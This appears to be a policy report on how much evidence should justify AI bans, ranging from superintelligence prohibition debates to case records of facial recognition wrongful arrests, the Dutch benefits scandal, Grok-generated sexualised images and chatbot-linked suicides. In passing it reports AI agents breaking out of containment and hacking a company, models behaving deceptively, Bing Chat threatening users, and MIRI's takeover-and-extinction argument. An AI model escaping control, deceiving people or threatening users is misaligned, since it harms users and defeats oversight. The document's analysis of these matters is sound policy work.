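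In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein builds this reasoning into a precautionary principle for irreversible harm. He describes regulators as accepting the burdens of precaution now in exchange for an "option" to prevent the harm later.

The result depends on what people learn during the pause. If nobody in the example learned anything, the legislature would face the same gamble afterwards but would have lost 10 by waiting, leaving it with 10 instead of the 20 that immediate permission offered. A ban that stopped all work on advanced AI could have this effect, because answering some questions about how such systems behave may require building systems closer to them.

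A ban can also close off options. Research teams break up and their skills are lost. Companies that profit from the ban may lobby to keep it after the reason for it has gone. A delayed treatment comes too late for people who have already died. Chisholm and Clarke make a related point about climate change, where failing to act causes the irreversible harm because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

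Sunstein notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, since time runs in one direction. Options therefore have to be compared by how many later choices each one rules out, not by whether they have some permanent consequence. By this measure, extinction is far worse than a ban, which a future parliament can repeal, even if the repeal comes late and the delay harms the people who waited. This supports a temporary ban more than a permanent one. The superintelligence statement provides for an end to its prohibition, but developing superintelligence later remains an option only if the research needed to reach a scientific consensus on safety stays legal during the ban.

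## How much evidence each side asks for

A legislature that accepts some version of precaution still has to decide how much evidence it needs before banning anything. Some writers on AI policy think governments should rarely forbid a technology before it has harmed anyone. Others reply that, for the worst dangers, waiting for harm means acting too late. Human rights groups often reject the question, because they think some practices should be illegal whether or not anyone can show harm.

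### Waiting for documented harm

The case for waiting has roughly this form:

- Bans take freedom and benefits away from many people who have harmed nobody.
- Governments should therefore ban something only on strong evidence of harm, and only if milder measures would not be enough.
- Some uses of AI have victims on record. Superintelligence has none.
- So governments may ban some harmful uses, but should rely on milder measures against superintelligence until the evidence is stronger.

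In May 2026 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan defended the demand for strong evidence in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may be dangerous enough for governments to keep some products off the market.

Kapoor and Narayanan call such measures extraordinary interventions. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm (such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse), or bypasses the normal process of government (for example, through an emergency declaration). The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be, and it must be stronger still if a less restrictive alternative could address the same risk. Kapoor and Narayanan do not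 rule out precaution altogether.

Their criteria distinguish between different kinds of cases that are all called "bans". Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, gives an example of executive action in the online magazine Persuasion. He writes that the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using the AI company Anthropic's model Fable 5, and that Anthropic then had to disable the model.

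| | Anticipated harm? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **City ordinance against live facial recognition by police** | Partly | No, the police do the scanning | No |
| **Act of Congress against superintelligence** | Yes | Depends on the danger | No |
| **Export controls on Fable 5** | Yes | Yes | Largely, since the executive acted alone |

A ban meant to stop terrorists from misusing a superintelligence burdens developers for someone else's crime. But advocates of a ban mostly fear that the system will escape its developer's control, in which case the developer is responsible. A ban by act of Congress would therefore be extraordinary mainly because nobody has yet observed the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is mainly about misuse, and their objection that a ban burdens developers unfairly is weaker for other harms.

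Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan, made a similar demand in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They called for "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", as quoted by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047. A permanent ban is about as committal as policy can be, much more so than a moratorium that expires after a year.

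Bommasani and colleagues also propose milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues object that nobody could tell when policymakers had met these milestones, and that a published database of AI risks arguably already satisfies the demand for a taxonomy. Without a clear endpoint, opponents of any law can always ask for more research.

People can also oppose use bans by demanding more evidence. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because he saw no massive evidence of it. They also quote the investor Martin Casado, who wants lawmakers to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk. A list of wrongful arrests would not meet Casado's standard by itself. Civil liberties groups therefore cannot assume that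 a test based on documented harm will favour them.

### Resilience as an alternative to bans

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, a system's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main example is computer security. When self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage on the early internet, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed fixes faster. People did not respond by restricting access to computers.

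Some helpful tools were also dangerous. Fuzzers, which feed unexpected inputs into software until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but defenders gained more, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker who learns a recipe from an AI model still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can stop the attacker by screening their orders, whether the recipe came from a model or a library. Resilience is therefore attractive when there is little evidence. A hospital that improves its computer security has spent its money usefully even if the AI attack it feared never happens, whereas a ban on a capability that turns out to be harmless has mostly drawbacks.

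Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that capability bans would last. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They argue that AI has no equivalent, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To enforce a ban, a government would have to restrict downloadable models, license new releases and perhaps limit where researchers may travel. They fear this would permanently expand state power, and recall the failed American attempt to control encryption software.

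Miotti disagrees about the bottleneck. In Persuasion, he points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images.

The two sides are partly describing different bans. Stopping superintelligence would require governments to watch the few organisations able to train the largest models, while stopping AI from helping hackers would require them to control systems that were at the frontier last year and that thousands of people can now run. Controlling chips would work much better for the first task. Miotti concedes, however, that better algorithms and hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. He treats this as a reason to hurry, but it also suggests that a ban might delay superintelligence only for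 a limited time.

Resilience also has limits. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at the patient coordination resilience requires. They also admit that attackers had the advantage for a while on the early internet, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that government action might have reduced the damage. For a person whom police have jailed on a false match, resilience can mean little more than a quick release and compensation. Nobody recovers from extinction, so resilience to that danger can only mean preventing the catastrophe or surviving its early stages.

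### Bans that need no victims

Under the human rights argument, a use of AI can be banned before it has harmed anyone. A government may restrict a right only if the restriction is lawful, necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. According to this argument, some uses of AI fail this test however well the software works, so the law should forbid them.

The freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) studied campaigns for AI red lines and found three common justifications: a technology is inaccurate, it threatens human rights in ways no safeguard can repair, or it gives institutions too much power over individuals. Only inaccuracy produces countable errors, and ARTICLE 19 warns campaigners not to rely on it alone. Vendors will improve their software, and greater accuracy makes a camera network more effective for surveillance.

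Emotion recognition shows how the justifications can combine. Companies sell software that they claim can infer what people feel from their faces. ARTICLE 19 argues that the underlying theory is discredited, so more training data will not make the software work. It also considers the attempt to read emotions an intrusion into people's mental lives. Software that worked perfectly would intrude further, because it would show employers what their workers actually felt.

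ARTICLE 19 wants to put the burden of proof on whoever seeks an exemption from a ban. A police force that wanted to keep scanning faces would have to show that the practice is lawful, necessary and proportionate, that a ban would damage public safety, and that no less intrusive method would work. Catastrophic-risk advocates ask something similar of AI laboratories. ARTICLE 19's position departs from a strict documented-harm test, although people often place rights campaigners on the documented-harm side of the debate. A ban on facial recognition before its first use would also be precautionary by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria.

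ARTICLE 19 notes that authorities adopted several bans only after the technology had harmed people, and it blames secrecy for the delay. Campaigners often learn about a system after an agency has bought it or a company has donated it, and then have to find out how officials use it before they can object. ARTICLE 19 wants public agencies to announce such plans in advance so that people can debate them before anyone is harmed, implying that a law passed after many people have been harmed came too late.

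As Kaminski argues, regulators who look for quantifiable risks can easily overlook this kind of claim. Numbers can also hide political choices. When American regulators had to decide what animal studies of carcinogens implied for humans, they adopted a factor of one hundred, which reflected their own judgement about caution rather than a scientific discovery. An agency that approved face-matching software because it erred only once in a thousand scans would likewise be making a political decision about how many people the police may wrongly stop.

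Her criticism also helps catastrophic-risk advocates. She cites Farber's observation that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify the risk.

The rights argument still requires evidence, because whether live scanning is necessary depends on how many wanted people it finds and whether officers could find them some other way. People also disagree about which rights matter most. ARTICLE 19 acknowledges that the public may accept biometric technology when officials present it as protection against crime, and people who accept it for that reason could say they have a right to safety.

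### When the first proof may be the catastrophe

The case for banning superintelligence on anticipated harm has roughly this form:

- Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed soon.
- Nobody knows how to control such a system.
- A superintelligence outside human control could kill everyone.
- Nobody could learn from that disaster and try again.
- So governments should prohibit superintelligence before anyone has observed the harm.

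*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills in the United States and Britain now seek such a ban.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, makes an especially strong version of the argument. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress will not stop at human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. It concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, the expected outcome is human extinction.

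Part of their support comes from the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one against the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without studying any human games. This is good evidence that AI can pass through the human level quickly, but weaker evidence that it would do so in science or politics. A Go program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, while nobody can test a new drug or a political strategy that way.

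The superintelligence statement of October 2025 rests on a weaker premise than MIRI's. A signatory only has to believe that scientists do not yet agree that superintelligence is safe, not that extinction is likely. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed it, defends this standard in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that nobody has done a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

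The comparison supports asking developers for a safety case before they proceed. However, the physicists could calculate the danger because they understood the reactions involved. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, which justifies Browne's demand but also makes it hard to meet.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* combines present evidence with a warning about the future. Its organisers say that some AI systems have already behaved deceptively, and that leading companies rate their newest models' potential for biological misuse as medium to high. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 because they expect intervention to become harder as capabilities grow. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the call, warns that people "may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes" with AI.

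The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, and one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Experiments can ease the dilemma only if their results carry over to later systems. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, doubts that they will. According to Reed, he thinks all the evidence for AI companies' safety plans comes from models that are still subhuman in important respects. Irving (2026) is an essay titled *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*.

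This reasoning shows that an absence of victims is poor evidence of safety, but not that superintelligence is dangerous. Advocates of a ban therefore also need positive evidence, and much of what they offer is testimony. Representative Yassamin Ansari, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies need to warn Congress before it acts. Their warnings deserve weight, especially when they conflict with the speaker's financial interests, but these engineers and scientists have never worked with a superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan have also argued that estimates of the probability of extinction are not meaningful without past data.

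Advocates of a ban also cite incidents. In September 2026, Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* pointed to OpenAI agents that had broken out of containment and hacked another company that summer. Later that month, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

If smaller disasters, or warning shots, come before a catastrophe, a legislature could wait for a more serious warning shot and still act in time. This complicates the claim that the first proof may be the catastrophe itself. Advocates can reply that a more capable system might hide its failures, or that its first serious failure might leave no chance to respond. If so, incidents with today's agents are also an uncertain guide to how a superintelligence would behave. They can still show that companies sometimes fail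 to contain the systems they already have, which is a reason to doubt they would contain stronger ones.

Even people who share the fear disagree about the remedy. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 because its researchers think people can slow it down but not prevent it. Miotti objects that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is true only if researchers would learn nothing useful in the extra years.

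### What a ban might forfeit

A reply to Miotti, also in Persuasion, begins by replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". An AI system that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine, perhaps even one that works against all such viruses. Advanced AI might also help people deflect an asteroid, limit climate change or prevent mass starvation after supply chains collapse. A ban could leave humanity without the tools it needs to survive.

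The objection is strongest against a ban on advanced AI in general. Miotti says that the bill his group drafted would let other AI development continue, so scientists could still use narrower systems to design vaccines. How much they would lose depends on how the law defines superintelligence. The promised benefits are also anticipated, since no superintelligence has designed a vaccine. Someone who dismisses extinction as speculative should be similarly skeptical of a promised universal vaccine.

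The reply also disputes the argument that AI is dangerous. It maintains that intelligence is a collection of abilities rather than a single quantity on which humans and machines can be compared, that self-improvement always reaches a limit, and that machines do not develop goals of their own. But a system could defeat human defenders by being better at hacking, planning and persuasion, even if no single number measured its intelligence. A limit on self-improvement would make AI safe only if it were low enough for people to remain in control. The dispute over goals matters more, because MIRI's argument depends on superintelligence pursuing goals that people did not intend.

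### Thin evidence as a reason to collect more

Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence both sides are waiting for comes from a skewed sample, so a government that responds only to existing evidence will systematically neglect some harms.

Selective disclosure is one reason the evidence of AI harm is incomplete. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure.

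Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can easily train a language model not to insult a demographic group, but the model may still associate that group with less flattering words, which is harder to detect. Safety tests can mislead too. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many of them mostly reflected a model's general capability.

A good safety record can hide a danger that has not yet caused harm. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and those successes had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. Many AI researchers work for or receive money from companies that regulation would affect. Five of the seventeen authors who asked for a high evidentiary standard had industry ties that their article did not disclose. These ties are a reason to read their argument carefully, but they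 do not refute it.

Casper and colleagues emphasise biases that make AI look safer than it is. Other biases make it look more dangerous than it is. Journalists report the arrest of an innocent man but seldom the thousands of scans after which nothing happened, and campaigners choose their most alarming cases. Better records would correct both kinds of error.

Casper and colleagues propose fifteen process rules for AI to obtain such records. Process regulation limits how developers do things with their systems, while substantive regulation limits what they may do. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. For AI, governments could protect whistleblowers and require developers to register their most advanced models, admit independent assessors, report serious incidents and document how to shut a system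 down.

Thin evidence is a reason to adopt registration and disclosure rules at once, because they produce the missing information. They are also a comparatively small burden, since a harmless company that has to register its model only does some unnecessary paperwork. Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough, because lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing in case an opponent uses the documents in court. Tobacco companies showed how an industry can use the resulting uncertainty to delay regulation.

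Casper and colleagues concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, which by their definition includes bans. Campaigners who cite their paper in support of a superintelligence ban therefore need a further argument, for instance that the harm would be irreversible. The paper also supports mandatory disclosure in the meantime, so opponents of a ban cannot cite it as a case for doing nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan write that people can agree on measures such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, whether or not they see AI as a normal technology.

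Disclosure rules would provide better evidence about some dangers than others. Reports from police forces could show fairly directly how often facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests. Reports from AI laboratories could reveal failed shutdowns, escapes and dangerous capabilities, but readers would still have to judge what these imply for systems that nobody has built.

### Evidence that could change minds

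Kapoor and Narayanan ask for a higher standard of evidence, so some evidence should be able to meet it. An obvious example would be an attack with AI that caused grave damage even though the defenders had invested in resilience and had the same tools. Evidence that a restriction would last for years without burdening the public much should also count, because they expect restrictions to be burdensome and to erode quickly. But they do not specify how much damage would be enough, and neither do Bommasani and his co-authors in their sentence about a high evidentiary standard.

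Better accuracy figures should not persuade ARTICLE 19 to drop its opposition to facial recognition. Evidence that the technology is necessary could matter in principle, since ARTICLE 19 sets out what the police would have to prove. But if a police force showed that live scanning found missing children whom no other method could find, ARTICLE 19 would still object that the system has to watch everybody else, and that such surveillance is disproportionate. That disagreement is about values, so more data would not resolve it.

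The superintelligence statement treats a scientific consensus on safety as evidence for lifting its prohibition. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* repeats this condition. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first. He suspects that governments would have to create an official institution to build it, which he considers the worst possible way to build it.

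Scientists might avoid this by gathering evidence from weaker systems, looking for methods that reveal a model's goals or training techniques that keep working as models become more capable. But if Irving is right that evidence from subhuman models may not carry over, such results might never produce a consensus. Advocates therefore need to say which results short of a working superintelligence would satisfy them. Otherwise they are asking for a permanent ban and should defend it as one. MIRI's prediction applies only to methods resembling today's, so it at least allows for new evidence.

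Opponents of a superintelligence ban have a matching obligation to name a warning sign on which they would act. The reply in Persuasion recommends dealing with undesirable effects "as they emerge", which cannot work if the effect is extinction. Some AI companies have already gone further in their written policies. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes a rule from OpenAI's safety framework that the company would halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company that adopts such a rule accepts that a test result can be enough to stop work before anyone has been hurt.

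## Records of people harmed by AI systems

Besides listing victims, supporters of a ban have to show that the AI system caused the harm, that a narrower rule would not have prevented it, and that the cases are typical of how people use the system. Evidence from policing, welfare, image generation and companion chatbots meets these conditions to very different degrees.

### Arrests after face recognition matches

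In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft that happened while he was driving home from work. According to a 2021 news report reposted on the site techyes, officers ran a poor-quality image through face recognition software and then put Williams's picture in a photo lineup. A security guard who had not seen the theft picked him out. Police held Williams for 30 hours, and the prosecutor's office later apologised.

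The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number of known cases in the United States at 15 in June 2026, one more than Yu and Wessler had listed. The added case was that of Jalil Richardson. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that he was jailed for 86 days over a stolen car sold in Jacksonville, Florida. His time cards showed that he had been at work in North Carolina. The case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is suing a detective in Kentucky, would probably be a sixteenth. Yu and Wessler note that most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black.

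Few people now dispute that these men and women were innocent, because prosecutors dropped the charges, and phone records, bank statements and employers provided alibis. People still disagree about how much the software contributed to the arrests. The Jacksonville sheriff's office denies that face recognition decided Richardson's arrest, although the only other identification method Reason magazine could find was a photo lineup.

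The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) contains an unusually full record of Porcha Woodruff's case. In 2023 a man in Detroit reported that a gunman had taken his car after he spent time with a woman he had just met. Police ran an image of the woman from a petrol station camera through facial recognition software, which returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed these to Woodruff, and two colleagues approved his choice. A detective then put a photo of her taken eight years earlier in a lineup. The victim chose it, saying he had spent hours with the suspect. A prosecutor and a magistrate authorised her arrest.

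LaShauntia Oliver, the officer in charge, realised police had arrested the wrong person as soon as she saw Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Oliver told a magistrate so the same day, but the charges lasted another 19 days. The Independent reports that Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but ruled for Oliver because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal minimum of evidence for an arrest. The lawyer said Woodruff would appeal.

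Levy had to decide whether an officer broke the law, not whether the software caused the arrest. Without the search, the detective would have had no reason to show the victim Woodruff's face, so in that sense the software did cause the arrest, and a ban would have prevented it. But the arrest also required an investigator to choose among 73 faces, a witness to make a mistake, and several officials to approve the result. Better work by any of them could also have prevented it.

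In at least one case the software made no mistake, so more accurate software would not have prevented the harm. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the arrest of a supermarket manager, whom it calls Nick, on suspicion of trying to entice a child online. A convicted sex offender had copied Nick's photos from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer. The software correctly identified Nick as the man in the photos, but police wrongly assumed that he had sent the messages.

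Police made a similar error with Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee who spent almost six months in jail for bank fraud in North Dakota. Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026) reports that officers in Fargo believed the software had analysed the banks' security footage. It had only compared Lipps's picture with the photo on a fake identity card the suspect used. The Fargo police chief later pointed out that the person pictured on a fake card may not be the person who used it.

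Corroborating every match would have prevented most of these arrests, and many forces already required it. Under the terms of the database that led police to Nick, which 221 agencies use, a result is only a lead. The Kentucky department where the detective works has the same policy, according to Osorio's complaint, as reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. Opponents of the technology can fairly argue that a written warning is a weak safeguard.

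However, requiring police to corroborate a facial recognition match sometimes works. Lipps was suspected of crimes in two neighbouring cities, Fargo and West Fargo. 24 Chasa's *Американка прекара 108 дни в затвора заради погрешно лицево разпознаване с AI* reports that, according to her complaint, West Fargo police declined to charge her because nobody had confirmed the match, while Fargo police went ahead. If that is accurate, both forces had the same evidence, and the one that insisted on corroboration did not wrongly charge her.

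Stricter rules are also available. Under its settlement with Williams, Detroit no longer lets officers request a warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup, the combination that led to Woodruff's arrest. The ACLU's April list includes three arrests by Detroit police from 2019 to 2023 and none since, but three is too few for the gap to prove much. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and held that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* explains that the judge had to take Osorio's allegations as true at that stage. Expecting to pay damages gives detectives a stronger reason to check a match than a policy alone does.

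It is hard to say how typical the known cases are, because nobody publishes the number of facial recognition searches that American police run. The 15 arrests could be a tiny share of them or a more serious one. The true number of wrongful arrests could also be much higher, because defendants who never learn about the search cannot report it. In the case of Randal Reid, mentioned at the start of this report, the detective's affidavit attributed the identification to "a credible source" and never mentioned software. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*, the same force had obtained warrants against two other people for the same theft, with the same wording.

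A lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, suggests that many cases might escape notice. Police there arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's cameras matched him with a man the casino had banned, even though Killinger's driving licence showed a different name. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports a filing alleging that police charged nearly 1,000 people a year through that one system. Most of them may have been correctly identified, but nobody has checked, and a person facing a minor trespassing charge may find it easier to pay a fine than to prove a mistake.

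### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Until 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud and demanded that many of them repay tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised many more parents as victims than were first estimated.

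The victims were selected partly through a self-learning AI model, which the authority used to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the scores depended partly on whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. It ruled this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed an application did not learn why it had received a high score.

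The model did not determine what happened to a family after an official opened its file. If parents could not document part of their own contribution, even a small part, the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back, and the highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019. Some investigations began with suspicions about a childcare agency, not with a score. The inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts.

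A ban on risk scoring would have left the repayment practice in place, and officials who chose files by hand could have ruined other families in the same way. Narrower rules against using nationality and requiring repayments in proportion to the error would probably have prevented more of the harm. The scandal is better evidence for banning discriminatory selection than for banning algorithms in welfare offices.

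Statistics Netherlands found that authorities had taken into care more than a thousand children of victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. When it later compared victims' families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made such measures more likely on average. The scandal may still have broken up particular families, but the number of children taken into care is, by itself, little evidence of how many.

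### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about three million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations.

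The group did not establish how many of the images showed real people who had not consented, so three million is not a count of victims. The harm is much easier to establish than in the police cases. If a woman finds a fake nude picture of herself, the system's output is itself the injury, and nobody has to show that it later led an official to act. She may suffer further if colleagues or relatives see the picture.

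If the user caused the harm and Grok was only the tool, that is a reason to punish the user, but it does not show that punishment is enough. In 2025 CNBC reported on more than 80 women in Minnesota whose photos an acquaintance had put through a "nudify" service, which makes fake nude images from ordinary photos. The women found no evidence that he had distributed the images, so laws against sharing them did not help. A rule covering the service would have applied earlier, when he made the images.

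X first limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers and then said that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. A legislature could require such a block without banning the whole system. A nudify service, however, has hardly any other functions to preserve. It also doesn't matter much whether the known victims are typical, since anyone who uses the service on a photo of someone who has not consented injures that person. Of the records discussed here, this one supports a use ban most directly.

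### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a character on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

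Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that Adam came to treat ChatGPT, a general assistant, as his closest confidant, and that it gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. In its response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had considered suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the product's terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

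The transcripts in such cases are strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but they cannot show what the teenager would have done without it. Both sides can also cite the same transcript, since it may contain a helpline number and, hours later, a reply that no counsellor would give. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This makes the parents' account more plausible but does not establish the cause of a particular death.

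The number of people who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot is not informative without a comparison. About 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If they had resembled the world's population, about 72,000 of them would have died by suicide within a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some would have discussed their feelings with it shortly before. A chatbot could cause or prevent hundreds of deaths a year without visibly changing a total that large. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use a chatbot.

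The dispute over causation also affects the choice of remedy. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. If young people are much more vulnerable than adults, an age limit might prevent most of the harm, while a ban on companion chatbots would also take them from lonely adults who value them. If the danger comes from long conversations with anyone in distress, an age limit would fail to protect many of the victims. The lawsuits involving teenagers cannot establish which is true, because lawyers and journalists choose cases likely to move a jury or a reader.

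### What incident databases count

Two public databases try to document AI harm more broadly than individual stories can. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, invites anyone to report harm or near harm involving an AI system. Editors review the submissions and group reports about the same event under one number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that uses software to search the world's news for relevant articles, sort them into incidents and hazards, and combine those that appear to describe the same event. The monitor therefore picks up many more events, but with less human checking.

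Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached at least 1,476 in 2026. The database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* lists the arrest of Kimberlee Williams under that number. She was arrested in June 2021, but the ACLU did not publicise the case until 2026, so a 2025 count of 2021's wrongful arrests from the database would have missed hers. The number of incidents also differs from the number of victims, because another entry covers at least eight wrongly arrested people.

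Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, about 56% more than for 2023. AI may have become more dangerous, more people may have used it, or reporters may have taken more interest in it. If the number of users had doubled over the same period, for example, incidents per user would have fallen by 22%. Calculating a rate of harm requires the number of harms and the number of uses, and news reports provide only an incomplete count of harms.

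News reports also favour harms that someone notices and can explain. An innocent man who is arrested knows that something has gone wrong, whereas a job applicant rejected by software usually has no idea that it misread her CV. Few of the Dutch parents who lost their benefits could have known that a model had scored them. A database can therefore establish that a kind of harm occurs and help a regulator decide where to look, but a harm with few entries may still be common.

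Police records do not always show when an AI system has harmed someone. Big Brother Watch says the inspectorate found that British forces were not recording how they used face recognition on stored images, so a person could become a suspect without any documented reason. Better incident reporting would be of limited use if the police kept no records of these searches.

### Systems that do not work

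An audit can find failures that no victim has reported, because the auditor tests the system instead of waiting for complaints. Audits can also help show what benefits a ban would give up, because they test whether a system works. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises policy debates for assuming that AI systems work and asking only whether people use them ethically. The paper describes several ways a system can fail. The task may be impossible, such as inferring criminality from a face. Engineers may have built the system badly, it may break down in conditions they did not foresee, or the seller may have exaggerated what it can do.

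Banning a system that does not work gives up little, because the loss from a ban, B in the cost-benefit rule given earlier, consists mostly of forgone benefits, and such a system has none. Even a modest record of harm could then justify a ban.

In 2023, the news organisation The Markup published a comparison of 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica had made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes that people later reported. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime of the right type at the right place and time. Patrols probably hadn't deterred the other predicted crimes, because the local police said they had hardly used the predictions. A city that banned this software would have lost almost nothing and saved the fee.

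Face recognition is a harder case, because it often works. HMICFRS considers searches of stored images a valuable and proportionate tool when police use them appropriately. But an audit can show that a system works much better for some people than others. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that British police use to search their national database. Webster summarises 2025 tests of police software in which false positives were most frequent for Black women, at 9.9%. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complains that nobody had previously told it about the bias.

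Some police forces act on such findings before anyone has been hurt. Essex Police paused live scanning after identifying potential problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force paused because of anticipated harm, and it presumably expects to resume once it has dealt with the problems. A ban based only on malfunction could also be temporary, which is why ARTICLE 19 warns campaigners not to rely on inaccuracy alone.

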